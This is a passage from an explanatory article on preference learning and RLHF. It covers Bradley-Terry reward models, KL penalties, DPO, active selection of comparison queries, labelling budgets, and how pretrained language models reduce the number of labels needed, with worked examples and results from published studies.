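# Why saving human labels stopped being the main problem in preference learning

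## What is preference learning, and when are labels its bottleneck?

Preference learning trains an AI system on judgements about which of two behaviours is better. A person looks at two answers, two summaries or two short clips of a robot moving, and picks the better one. Each judgement is called a comparison, a preference label or just a label. Developers use this method when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a rule for it. For example, most readers can tell which of two summaries is more useful to them, even though nobody has a formula for a good summary.

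The method comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. Normally an engineer has to program that reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) credits two groups of researchers with independently proposing in 2011 that the goal be inferred from people's choices instead. This is now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and most people who have heard of it did so because of ChatGPT. It has since become one part of a longer process, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, then on examples of good answers, then on preferences. They also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

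Every human label takes somebody's time, so researchers long focused on using fewer labels. Kaufmann and colleagues call this crucial. Whether it is crucial for a given project depends on how the labels are used in training and what else the same money could buy.

### From one comparison to a trained model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, shows the whole process on a small scale. The project trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a nervous 20-year-old asks for tips before a first date at the beach. Summary A mentions that this is the writer's first ever date, that the pair will cycle there, and that the writer is nervous. Summary B mentions a date at the beach with a girl the writer met a few days ago, and asks what to bring. If a labeller reads the post and both summaries and picks A, that choice is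 one comparison.

The next step is to fit a reward model, a model that gives each summary a score. The team took a language model that could already write summaries and added an output layer that produces a single number, r. To connect scores with choices they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that a labeller will choose A about 73% of the time, because exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum is 0.73. Only the gap matters, so scores of 11 and 10 give the same answer. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 3 means the labeller will choose the higher-scoring option about 95% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the same formula to train systems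 on Atari games and simulated robots. It compares the scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who will win.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model until its predictions match the labels as well as possible. For each comparison, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the labeller's choice. With a gap of 1 in A's favour, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. Training lowers the average loss over the whole dataset, which had 64,832 comparisons in this project. One unusual label does little harm because the formula gives some probability to either choice.

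The reward model then replaces the labeller, so nobody has to read summaries at this stage. The policy (the system being trained) writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Stiennon and colleagues repeated this process for a million summaries, many times the number of comparisons they had bought.

High scores alone are a risky target, because the reward model is only an approximation of the labellers. The team therefore subtracted a penalty:

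reward = r(summary) − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

The number β sets how strict the penalty is, and in the main runs it was 0.05. If training has made a summary 100 times likelier than it was under the starting model, the logarithm is about 4.6 and the policy loses 0.23 from its score. The penalty keeps the output varied and keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. When the researchers optimized policies more and more strongly against an earlier reward model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until higher scores went with summaries that people liked less. Labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitating examples.

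*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons with a simple classification loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method, DPO, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It measures both probabilities against the starting model, and β times the change in log-probability replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula.

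### Efficiency, selection, quality and coverage

A method's label efficiency is how good a result it reaches with a given number of comparisons. If method X needs 5,000 comparisons and method Y needs 10,000 to reach the same result, X is twice as label-efficient.

Active query selection is one way to reduce the number of labels needed. The algorithm chooses which pairs go to the labeller, usually those from which it should gain the most information. The natural baseline is to choose pairs at random. Label efficiency can also improve without active selection. For example, a reward model built on a capable language model might need fewer comparisons than one trained from scratch, even if the pairs for both are chosen at random.

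Label quality is how closely and consistently the labels match the judgement that the developers want to capture. Stiennon and colleagues measured it by comparing their labellers' choices with their own. On pairs that several people had judged, a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority view of three labellers agreed 77% of the time. Using three labellers improved the labels for the same pairs but took three times the work. The team usually collected one label per pair because they wanted more pairs. Perfect agreement was not possible, since the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on one set of summaries.

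Coverage is how well the labelled responses represent those that the trained policy will produce. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) measures it by dividing the probability that the policy produces a response by the probability that the source of the labelled data produces it, and taking the largest such ratio over all possible responses. A smaller ratio means better coverage. If the policy writes a certain summary half the time and the data source would have written it once in a thousand attempts, the ratio for that summary is 500. If the source would never have written it, the ratio is infinite. This measure doesn't depend on the number of labels or their accuracy. Ten thousand careful judgements of one-sentence summaries may be useless for a policy that has drifted into writing whole paragraphs. A hurried labeller can also produce bad labels for paragraphs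 that are just like the ones the policy writes.

### What should the next $1,000 buy?

Here, a bottleneck is the input for which an extra dollar or hour would improve the result most, regardless of how much that input has already cost or contributed.

Each new label usually helps less as the dataset grows. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling added about 1.1% to accuracy. Going from 32,000 to 64,000 takes four times as many new labels as going from 8,000 to 16,000 for roughly the same gain, so each new label adds about a quarter as much. Doubling the size of the model added about 1.8%, but that does not prove that model size was the bottleneck. One doubling may cost far more than the other, so the gains have to be compared per dollar.

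An invented example makes this concrete. A team is training a summariser and measures success by how often readers prefer its output, in percentage points. It has $1,000 to spend and three options:

- More labels. A label costs 50 cents, so the money buys 2,000. Each doubling of the total adds 2 points.
- Better labels. The instructions have a flaw that leads labellers to reward length, which spoils a tenth of the comparisons and costs 1 point overall. Rewriting the instructions costs $500, and the other $500 pays for judging up to 1,000 spoiled pairs again.
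- More compute. The money pays for a larger reward model, which adds 0.3 points.

| Labels already collected | Gain from more labels | Gain from better labels | Gain from more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With 1,000 labels, spending $1,000 on new ones triples the dataset and helps far more than the alternatives. With 10,000, it adds only a fifth, and repairing the flaw is worth twice as much. With 100,000, there are 10,000 spoiled pairs and the money repairs only a tenth of them, so compute is the best purchase. This order can reverse. Once the team with 10,000 labels has repaired the flaw, it should spend its next $1,000 on new labels again, because they still gain 0.5 compared with 0.3 for compute. Compute becomes the better purchase only at around 18,000 labels.

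Researchers have begun to study real budgets in this way. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) treats the choice between kinds of human judgement as an allocation problem. Its method sets each item's probability of receiving each kind of label so that the final estimate is as precise as possible for a fixed expected cost. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) divides a fixed budget between written demonstrations and comparisons. In its simulations on mathematics tasks, the exact split mattered less as demonstrations became more expensive. If several splits work about equally well, the project may have no single bottleneck worth looking for.

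### Three claims that people confuse

The claim that labels are no longer the problem may mean that labels are cheap, that more labels add little, or that choosing carefully what to label adds little. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

We can't tell from the price of labels whether they are the bottleneck. For their Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, which is less than a cent per label. Spending on labels can still be large, and Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 with a data vendor as a smaller one. But a lower price can actually make labels the bottleneck. Take the invented team with 100,000 labels, and assume that it has already fixed the flaw in its instructions. If the price of a label fell to 5 cents, $1,000 would buy 20,000 more and add about 0.5 points, enough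 for labels to overtake compute as the bottleneck.

The claim that more labels add little applies only to a particular dataset size and kind of label. To test it, a team has to train on datasets of different sizes and compare the results. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that adding 12 million unchecked, unfiltered pairs brought almost no gain, while adding curated pairs kept helping, so a team that saw only the unfiltered data would have wrongly concluded that it had enough labels.

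To test whether choosing which pairs to label helps, researchers can label equal numbers of selected and random pairs and compare the results. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, methods that pick uncertain pairs often beat random selection, but in some experiments random selection did surprisingly well. Labels may still be valuable when selection adds little. If every pair in the pool is about equally informative, there is nothing to gain by choosing among them, but each new label may still help a lot.

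Selection can also work well when labels are not the bottleneck. Suppose that selection makes each new label in the invented example worth two random ones. For a team that already has 1,000 labels, 2,000 selected labels would add 4.6 points, compared with 3.2 for 2,000 random ones. For a team that has 100,000, the gains would be 0.11 and 0.06 points. Selection halves the number of labels needed in both cases, but the second team would hardly notice, because it has so little to gain from more labels of any kind. The saving would matter much more to that team if each comparison took a specialist an hour.

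## How did early methods choose which comparisons to ask for?

Before developers trained chatbots on comparisons, researchers used comparisons mainly to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs. An agent (a system that acts in a game or a simulated world) may need thousands of hours of practice to play an Atari game well, which is too much for a person to watch and score move by move. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the amount of human feedback required had to fall by several orders of magnitude before researchers could use it to train such agents.

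The program also started with no information about what the person wanted and had to build a complete reward function from the person's answers. When a person chooses between a car that speeds up at a junction and one that slows down, the choice carries at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh explain in *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library of selection methods. One bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) called preference learning "very inefficient" because it tries to recover a complicated function from such answers.

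Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) noted in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people struggle to demonstrate the movement of a robot arm with many joints, or to rate a movement with a number. Comparisons were easy to give, so researchers kept using them and tried to learn as much as possible from each one.

### Ten questions or two thousand

Suppose that a passenger in a self-driving car cares about speed and comfort, and that we want to learn how the passenger trades one off against the other:

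reward = w × speed + (1 − w) × comfort

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. We show the passenger two clips of the same journey. The car in clip A is faster by a points, and the ride in clip B is more comfortable by b points. The passenger will choose A if w × a is larger than (1 − w) × b, which happens when w is above b / (a + b). Each comparison therefore tests whether w is above a threshold that we set by choosing the clips. The threshold is 0.5 if the two advantages are equal, and 0.75 if B's advantage in comfort is three times A's advantage in speed.

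Suppose the true value of w is 0.3. We start with a threshold of 0.5, and the passenger chooses the comfortable ride, so w is below 0.5. We try 0.25 next. The passenger chooses the fast ride, so w is between 0.25 and 0.5. A threshold of 0.375 then narrows the range to 0.25 to 0.375. Each question halves the range, so after ten questions its width is 1/1,024.

Now suppose we pick the thresholds at random. If all values of w are equally likely at the start, the range that contains w has an average width of 2 / (n + 2) after n questions. Ten random questions leave a range of about 1/6, and we need about 2,000 to get down to 1/1,024. Most of those questions are wasted, because once we have narrowed w down to a range of 1/100, about 99 in 100 random thresholds fall outside it, and we already know the passenger's answer.

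A reduction from 2,000 questions to 10 is about the largest to expect, because the example has a perfectly consistent passenger and a single unknown number. If the passenger gives the wrong answer one time in ten, there is only a 35% chance that all ten answers are right. After a wrong answer, plain halving permanently discards the half that contains w. A more careful program rules out no value of w and only makes some values less probable. Even the best possible program, however, needs about 19 questions on average instead of 10, because an answer that is wrong a tenth of the time provides only about 0.53 bits of information.

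Real people also make more mistakes when the options are close. In this example, the gap between the scores in the Bradley-Terry model is (a + b) × (w − threshold). If a + b is 10 and the threshold is within 0.01 of w, the gap is at most 0.1. The passenger then chooses the better clip at most about 52.5% of the time, and the answer gives less than 1/500 of a bit of information. Halving leads to such questions because it moves the threshold closer and closer to w.

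Choosing questions carefully also has less advantage over asking random ones when there are more weights. Finding each of 100 weights to within about 1/1,000 takes at least 1,000 answers, however well we choose the questions. Random questions take much longer to become redundant, because after only a few answers, almost any new question is about a combination of weights that earlier answers left open.

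### From whole performances to short clips

In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) applied the halving idea to robots. They were motivated by swarms, where an expert can see whether the swarm as a whole behaves well but can't write a reward for each robot. The robot performs a new behaviour, the expert decides whether it beats the best one so far, and the program uses the answer to pick the next behaviour to show.

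The program grouped similar sensor and motor readings into situations and described each performance by the share of time the robot spent in each situation. It scored a performance with a weighted sum of these shares. After a few answers, many settings of the weights still fit all the expert's choices. The ideal question would split these settings in half, as a threshold of 0.5 does for the passenger.

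Akrour and colleagues cared more about getting a good robot than about knowing the weights exactly, so they estimated how good the winner of each possible comparison would be. They added up the new behaviour's score under the weight settings where it would win and the old best behaviour's score under the rest. A behaviour that was sure to lose could not raise this total, so the program preferred one with a real chance of being much better. Because the exact calculation took too long, the program represented each of the two groups of settings by a single point near its centre.

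The team tested APRIL on two simulated problems: choosing drug doses for cancer patients, and Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A program acted as the expert. On both problems, APRIL needed about 15 comparisons to match a method that had received an expert demonstration at the start. In a separate artificial test, the team raised the number of unknown weights from 10 to 100, and random selection then did as well as their selection rule. Their single-point approximation also gets worse with more weights, so it's unclear from this test whether the problem was the approximation or selection itself.

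In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, replaced whole performances with pairs of short clips that start from the same position. Their program kept a sample of policies that were plausible given the answers so far, and they tried two ways of using it:

- Query by disagreement draws two policies from the sample and runs both from the same start. If they behave differently enough, the program shows the two clips to the expert.
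- Expected belief change makes many candidate pairs. For each pair, the program works out how far either answer would shift its probabilities, weights the two shifts by how likely the answers are, and asks about the pair with the largest result. This took about ten times as much computation.

On Mountain Car, 50 questions chosen by expected belief change worked as well as more than 500 random ones. Selection also helped a lot with balancing a pole on a cart. The researchers found that the two clips in a random pair were often hard to tell apart and that later pairs resembled earlier ones. Many different policy settings produced nearly the same driving, so a random pair often wasted the expert's time.

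Choosing which comparisons to ask for barely helped on the other two problems. One was swinging a two-part robot up into a handstand, which took only 25 randomly chosen questions to solve. The other was balancing a bicycle. Most starting positions end in a fall whatever the rider does, so the team used only starts close to balance. Good and bad riding are easy to tell apart from those starts, so random pairs were informative.

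There are two reasons to be cautious about the tenfold saving on Mountain Car. First, the random baseline drew its policies from the starting assumptions without using any of the expert's answers, whereas the active methods drew theirs from a sample updated with those answers. Part of the gain may therefore come from showing the expert better policies rather than from choosing better pairs. Second, the expert was a program whose errors followed the same noise model used in the learner.

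### Three ways to score a question

Most later methods score every candidate pair and select the one with the highest score for comparison. They usually choose one pair or one batch at a time, because finding the best whole sequence is too hard to compute. The three scores below are all meant to measure uncertainty, but they define it differently.

Sadigh and colleagues used volume removal. Every possible setting of the weights is a point in a space, and each question should remove as much of that space as possible. In the version that Bıyık and colleagues describe, the calculation goes like this:

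1. Draw a sample of weight settings that fit the answers so far.
2. For a candidate pair, compute the probability under each setting that the person picks A, and call the average p.
3. If the person picks A, the settings lose a total share of 1 − p of their probability. If the person picks B, they lose p.
4. Weight the two losses by how likely the answers are, which gives p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p, or 2p(1 − p).

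In the passenger example, a first threshold of 0.5 scores 0.5, the highest possible, while 0.9 scores only 0.18 because we can already guess the answer. Sadigh and colleagues had their program compose new pairs of driving manoeuvres instead of picking from a fixed list. The program needed fewer questions to find the desired reward than methods that didn't select questions or didn't compose them. The team also tried it with people.

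Two identical clips also get a score of 0.5, the highest possible. The person can only guess between them, so p is 0.5 under every setting of the weights. Bıyık and colleagues report that, for this reason, volume removal often produces pairs that look very similar.

Information gain, also called mutual information, fixes this problem. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A prediction of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, a prediction of 90% or 10% has 0.47, and a certain prediction has 0. The score is:

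information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

The first term is high when we don't know what the person will answer. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the weights, because the person finds the two options about equally good. The difference is how much we can expect to learn about the weights from the answer.

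Computing either score requires a sample of plausible reward functions. Drawing one is manageable when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, but much harder when it is a neural network with thousands of weights. Ensemble disagreement uses a few trained networks as a substitute for that sample. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the labels, with some labels repeated and others left out. The models should agree where the labels are enough to determine the answer and differ elsewhere. Each model predicts which clip the person will choose, and the program picks the pairs whose predictions have the highest variance (the average squared distance from their mean) across the three models.

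Suppose three models predict chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the person will choose A. The mean is 0.5 and the differences from it are 0.4, 0 and −0.4, so the variance is (0.16 + 0 + 0.16) / 3, or about 0.107. The information gain is the entropy of the average prediction, which is 1 bit, minus the average entropy of the separate predictions, which is (0.47 + 1 + 0.47) / 3, or about 0.65 bits. The result is about 0.35 bits. If all three models predict 0.5, the variance and the information gain are both zero.

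| Predicted chance that the person picks A | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.107 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

Volume removal can't distinguish the top two rows, because the average prediction is 0.5 in both. In the top row, the models' predictions conflict, so a person's answer would help us decide which models to believe. In the middle row, the models all rate the two clips as equally good, so we would be paying for an answer that is effectively random.

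Three models that share a mistake will agree with each other, so the variance will be low and the program will never ask about the mistake. The measure of disagreement also matters. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) counted each model's prediction as a vote for A or B and computed the variance of the votes. With three models, every split vote has a variance of 0.22. Predictions of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49 therefore count as much as predictions of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, although the first case is practically a tie. More models make the measure finer. In one of the paper's tests with a hopping robot, going from three models to seven raised the final score from about 1,025 to 1,116, and going to fourteen brought no further gain.

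When a program requests many labels at once, the pairs with the highest scores tend to be nearly the same, so after the person has judged one, the rest are mostly redundant. According to Bıyık and colleagues, the usual remedy is to take a larger set of high-scoring pairs and pick a varied batch from it.

Robotics researchers still use these ideas. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes the state of the art as picking one question at a time, the one with the highest information score. *CRED* (2026) keeps information gain as the goal but also varies the robot's environment, because some differences show up only in certain environments.

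### What selection added in 2017

Christiano and colleagues wanted to know whether these methods would work for much harder tasks. Earlier tasks had mostly involved a few moving parts or hand-designed features. Theirs included simulated robots with dozens of moving parts and Atari games in which the reward model saw only the screen. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's work but used less than ten times as much human time, because the clips lasted only one or two seconds. Contractors usually answered in three to five seconds.

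The team used 700 human comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. For the robot tasks, they collected a quarter of the comparisons at the start, using behavior from an untrained policy, and the rest during training at a gradually falling rate. To choose new questions, the program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it would show and kept those for which the three reward models' predictions differed most.

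With 700 labels and no access to the true reward, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on it. The Atari results were more mixed. The agents improved substantially in most games and sometimes matched ordinary reinforcement learning, but agents trained on human labels failed to get past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour of their time.

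The researchers called their selection rule a "crude approximation". To find out how much it contributed, they replaced it with random selection and left everything else in place. The test used 700 labels per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game, all produced by a program that knew the true reward. In some tasks, the agent did worse with the rule than with random selection.

The simulated labels contained no errors, so labelling mistakes can't explain this result. A likelier reason is that disagreement between the reward models is a poor measure of how much an answer would help the agent. Three models may disagree strongly about which of two ways of falling over is worse, but the answer won't help a robot learn to walk. Always picking the most disputed pairs may also fill the dataset with odd clips and leave the model with few examples of ordinary behaviour. The team wrote that a program should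 ideally ask the question with the highest expected value of information, meaning the one whose answer is expected to improve the agent's behaviour most. To calculate that, the program would have to predict how the agent would behave after each possible answer about every pair it might choose.

Most of the saving in human labels came from the reward model itself. The researchers estimated that it cut the human feedback needed by a factor of about a thousand, and people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. By then, labels cost about as much as computing time, and training worked badly when labels were gathered only at the start, so the choice of pairs wasn't the only thing left to improve.

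### Better clips and imperfect teachers

The next large improvement changed the clips from which the program picked its questions. An untrained robot mostly twitches, so a person comparing two clips of it can't teach it much, whichever pair the program selects. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) therefore lets the robot explore before anybody labels anything. During this phase the robot is rewarded for reaching positions and movements far from those it has already tried, so the person's first questions show a wide range of behaviour.

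PEBBLE also gets more out of each label by keeping old experience and rescoring all of it whenever the reward model changes. Earlier methods mostly discarded it because its scores came from an outdated reward model. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, rescoring improved performance considerably, and the exploration phase improved it further.

With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. The 2017 method, rebuilt with a newer learning algorithm, still fell short of an agent trained on the true reward with that same algorithm, even with 2,100 comparisons. Lee and colleagues also taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, while the 2017 team used 900. The experiments weren't the same, so this isn't a clean measure of progress, but the difference is large.

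In a separate test of how to choose pairs, both ensemble disagreement and an entropy rule beat random selection for the four-legged robot. The entropy rule picks the pairs for which the predicted choice is closest to 50:50. Neither rule helped for two simpler robots.

These labels all came from a program that never made a mistake, as in most such experiments. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that tests what happens with less reliable teachers. It has two walking tasks, two robot-arm tasks, and simulated teachers with different weaknesses. One flips 10% of its answers, and another answers more randomly the closer the two clips are in quality. A third gives more weight to the end of a clip. Others may call a tie, or skip a pair in which neither clip shows anything good.

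Both PEBBLE and the 2017 method did fairly well when the labels were correct and often did badly when the teacher made errors. On the four-legged robot, teachers who could call ties or skip pairs were more useful than the perfect teacher who always had to choose. A selection rule that favors 50:50 pairs will keep sending the teacher the questions most likely to produce errors. In the passenger example those answers carried almost no information, and here they can also make the reward model less accurate.

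### Why the results disagree

Shin and colleagues report the most detailed numbers. They worked offline, so their program picked pairs of clips from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. Before comparing selection rules, they checked whether the reward made any difference to the final policy, and in many standard tests it didn't. On one dataset of a hopping robot, an agent trained with a constant reward scored 1,127, while one trained on the true reward scored 1,046. If a meaningless reward works just as well, the test can't show whether one selection rule is better than another, which may explain some of the field's "no difference" results.

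They therefore focused on five tasks where a meaningless reward clearly hurt performance. The table compares random selection with ensemble disagreement. On its scale, 0 is a random policy and 100 is an agent trained on the true reward. Each figure comes from three training runs. The last two columns use the interquartile mean, which here gives two thirds of the weight to the middle run, so one unusual run matters less.

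| Task | Random, mean | Disagreement, mean | Random, interquartile mean | Disagreement, interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 96.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 90.6 | 91.4 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 99.3 | 101.6 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 75.2 | 138.5 |
| Motorway traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | not given | not given |

Ensemble disagreement did better than random selection on four of the five tasks. Random selection was clearly ahead on the traffic task, although the paper's discussion says disagreement won on all five. The size of the gains is also uncertain. In the medium maze, disagreement leads by 15 points on the ordinary mean but by less than one on the interquartile mean, so nearly all of that lead comes from one or two runs. Changing the algorithm that trained the policy also changed which selection rule looked best. With only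 three runs each, the results support little more than a modest average advantage for disagreement.

The researchers then varied how many labelled comparisons the running robot started with, using 25, 50 or 100 before selection began and adding ten more per round. Selecting by disagreement beat random selection in all three cases, but the gap was largest at 50, where disagreement scored 41.6 and random selection scored 34.2. The researchers think that 25 labels are too few to train an ensemble that can estimate its own uncertainty. With 100, the reward model is already good, so extra labels improve it little.

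This explains a good deal of the earlier disagreement. The handstand task was nearly finished after 25 random questions, and the simpler robots in the PEBBLE tests were probably also easy enough that random pairs were sufficient to train the reward model. In Mountain Car most random pairs were near-duplicates, so avoiding them could help much more. The four-legged robot was harder to teach than the others, and better questions helped there. The losses in 2017 need a further explanation, because having little room for improvement would make selection useless but not harmful. The most plausible explanation is that high variance among three small networks was a poor predictor of which answers would help the agent.

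Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated labellers, but Shin and colleagues ran a small study with six people, each of whom judged 100 random pairs from the medium maze. The program then picked from these answers as if it were asking the questions one by one. Ensemble disagreement again did best, with a score of 122.6 compared with 134.6 for an agent trained on the true reward. Because people had labelled every pair beforehand, the study didn't test whether they find the chosen questions harder to answer.

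## What did pretrained language models change?

In the robot and Atari experiments, the reward model had to learn nearly everything about people's wishes from labels. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked whether it was feasible to collect enough labels to do this for realistic tasks. A table that stores a score for every possible situation would work if labels were unlimited, but when they are limited, the result depends on how well the reward model generalizes, meaning how accurately it scores behaviour nobody has judged.

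They suggested that this might become easier as agents improve, because an agent that is good at many real tasks may already have learned concepts such as fairness, cooperation and what other people are thinking. Telling it which of these concepts matter could then take far less effort than teaching them from scratch. But they also noted that a change to an image too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it, so a network's concepts may differ from ours even when its answers usually match. If so, even a large number of labels might not be enough.

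Within a year, researchers at OpenAI used a language model to test the hopeful half of this forecast. Pretraining teaches such a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, without any preference labels. The knowledge and habits it picks up are its pretrained prior, and they can reduce the need for labels in two ways.

### Finding a direction among existing features

A pretrained network turns every text into a long list of numbers, or features. The reward model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) is a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with an added layer that computes a weighted sum of GPT-2's 1,280 final features. Only this added layer starts with random weights. If the features already capture what people care about, the labels are needed mainly to set those weights.

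Suppose, to keep it simple, that the network has just two features, one for how cheerful a text is and one for how vivid it is:

score = u × cheerfulness + v × vividness

Text A has a cheerfulness of 0.9 and a vividness of 0.2, while text B has a cheerfulness of 0.4 and a vividness of 0.7. If labellers want happy writing, suitable weights might be u = 4 for cheerfulness and v = 0 for vividness. A then scores 3.6 and B scores 1.6, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives A an 88% chance of winning. If they want vivid writing, u = 0 and v = 4 give A only a 12% chance. The features are the same in both cases, and the labels are needed only to determine which direction is "better".

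With two features, that direction is a single angle. If the texts differ in random directions and the labeller is perfectly consistent, n comparisons narrow the angle to a range that averages 360 / (n + 1) degrees, which is 10 degrees for 35 comparisons.

Without the features, a reward model could instead have a separate weight for each of 10,000 words. It would have no information about which words are alike, so a choice that depends on "grinned" wouldn't help it score "beamed". Each answer provides at most one bit, so just learning whether each word makes a text happier or sadder would take at least 10,000 answers, and the model still couldn't handle "not happy".

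Simple weighted sums of a real network's features can be surprisingly informative, even though no single number neatly measures cheerfulness. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) describes a test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solving mathematics problems. The researchers averaged the features over each solution, compressed them to 50 numbers and fitted a linear classifier. It distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning about 80% of the time, whichever layer of the network the features came from. However, the Llama model had already been trained to follow instructions, and correctness is only one part of what people prefer. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) is more relevant to pretraining because it reports that models with no other training already encode information about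 preferences. It uses linear classifiers to extend a set of labels to unlabelled examples.

### Choosing among plausible answers

The second saving comes from the policy. Unlike an untrained robot, a pretrained language model behaves sensibly before it has seen any labels. It writes fluent text, so random pairs of its answers are usually worth comparing.

Ziegler and colleagues relied on this. They asked labellers to judge only the style of a text and used the penalty for drifting from the starting model to keep the writing coherent and on topic. When they removed the penalty in a test with an automatic reward for positive writing, the policy produced repeated words such as "easily easily easily".

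With the penalty in place, the best possible policy has a simple form:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the starting model writes a cheerful continuation one time in ten, and cheerful continuations get 3β more reward than others. Since exp(3) is about 20, the odds of a cheerful continuation rise from 1:9 to about 20:9, which raises their share from 10% to 69%. If the starting model produces the wanted behaviour once in a million attempts, the same reward raises that only to about once in 50,000, and if the starting probability is zero, it stays at zero.

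*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly distinguishes elicitation, which makes behaviour already within the model's reach more likely, from creation, which extends that reach. Reinforcement learning with a strict penalty may only elicit. We should therefore expect a small number of labels to work well for elicitation, but we have much less reason to expect this for creation.

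### Five thousand labels for style, sixty thousand for summaries

Ziegler and colleagues tried two style tasks in which the model continued a short book excerpt with 24 tokens (words or pieces of words). Labellers hired through the company Scale AI saw four continuations and picked the happiest in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. A choice among four can carry up to two bits of information, so these labels could be more informative than ordinary comparisons between two continuations.

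The researchers then tested the trained models on 1,024 new excerpts, with three people judging each one. The model trained on 5,000 labels beat the original in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for description. It beat a model trained on 20,000 labels in 48% and 47% of cases. Chance can easily move such a figure by three points, so four times as many labels had no clear benefit in this test. A model trained on 10,000 labels did about as well, and performance dropped only below 5,000.

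With pretraining, about as many labels as Christiano and colleagues had used for an Atari game (5,500) were enough to steer a system that writes open-ended English. This doesn't show that pretraining reduced the number of labels compared with earlier work. The comparison of 5,000 labels with 20,000 also can't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of an easy task, because every model in it had the same pretraining.

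The number of labels needed also depends on the goal. In a preliminary experiment with a smaller model, the team replaced the labellers with a program that rated how positive a text was. It took 20,000 to 60,000 simulated labels to do nearly as well as training directly on the program's ratings, which is harder than beating the original model. But people preferred the policy trained on 5,000 human labels to one optimized for the program's ratings in 77% of comparisons.

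Summarization was harder. The team trained models to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, using 15,000, 30,000 or 60,000 labels. The table shows ROUGE scores, which measure how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one, and how often people preferred the 60,000-label model to each of the others.

| Labels | ROUGE, Reddit | ROUGE, news | 60,000-label model preferred, Reddit | 60,000-label model preferred, news |
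|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 10.1 | 29.6 | 79% | 47% |
| 30,000 | 11.0 | 27.0 | 40% | 62% |
| 60,000 | 11.2 | 28.7 | – | – |

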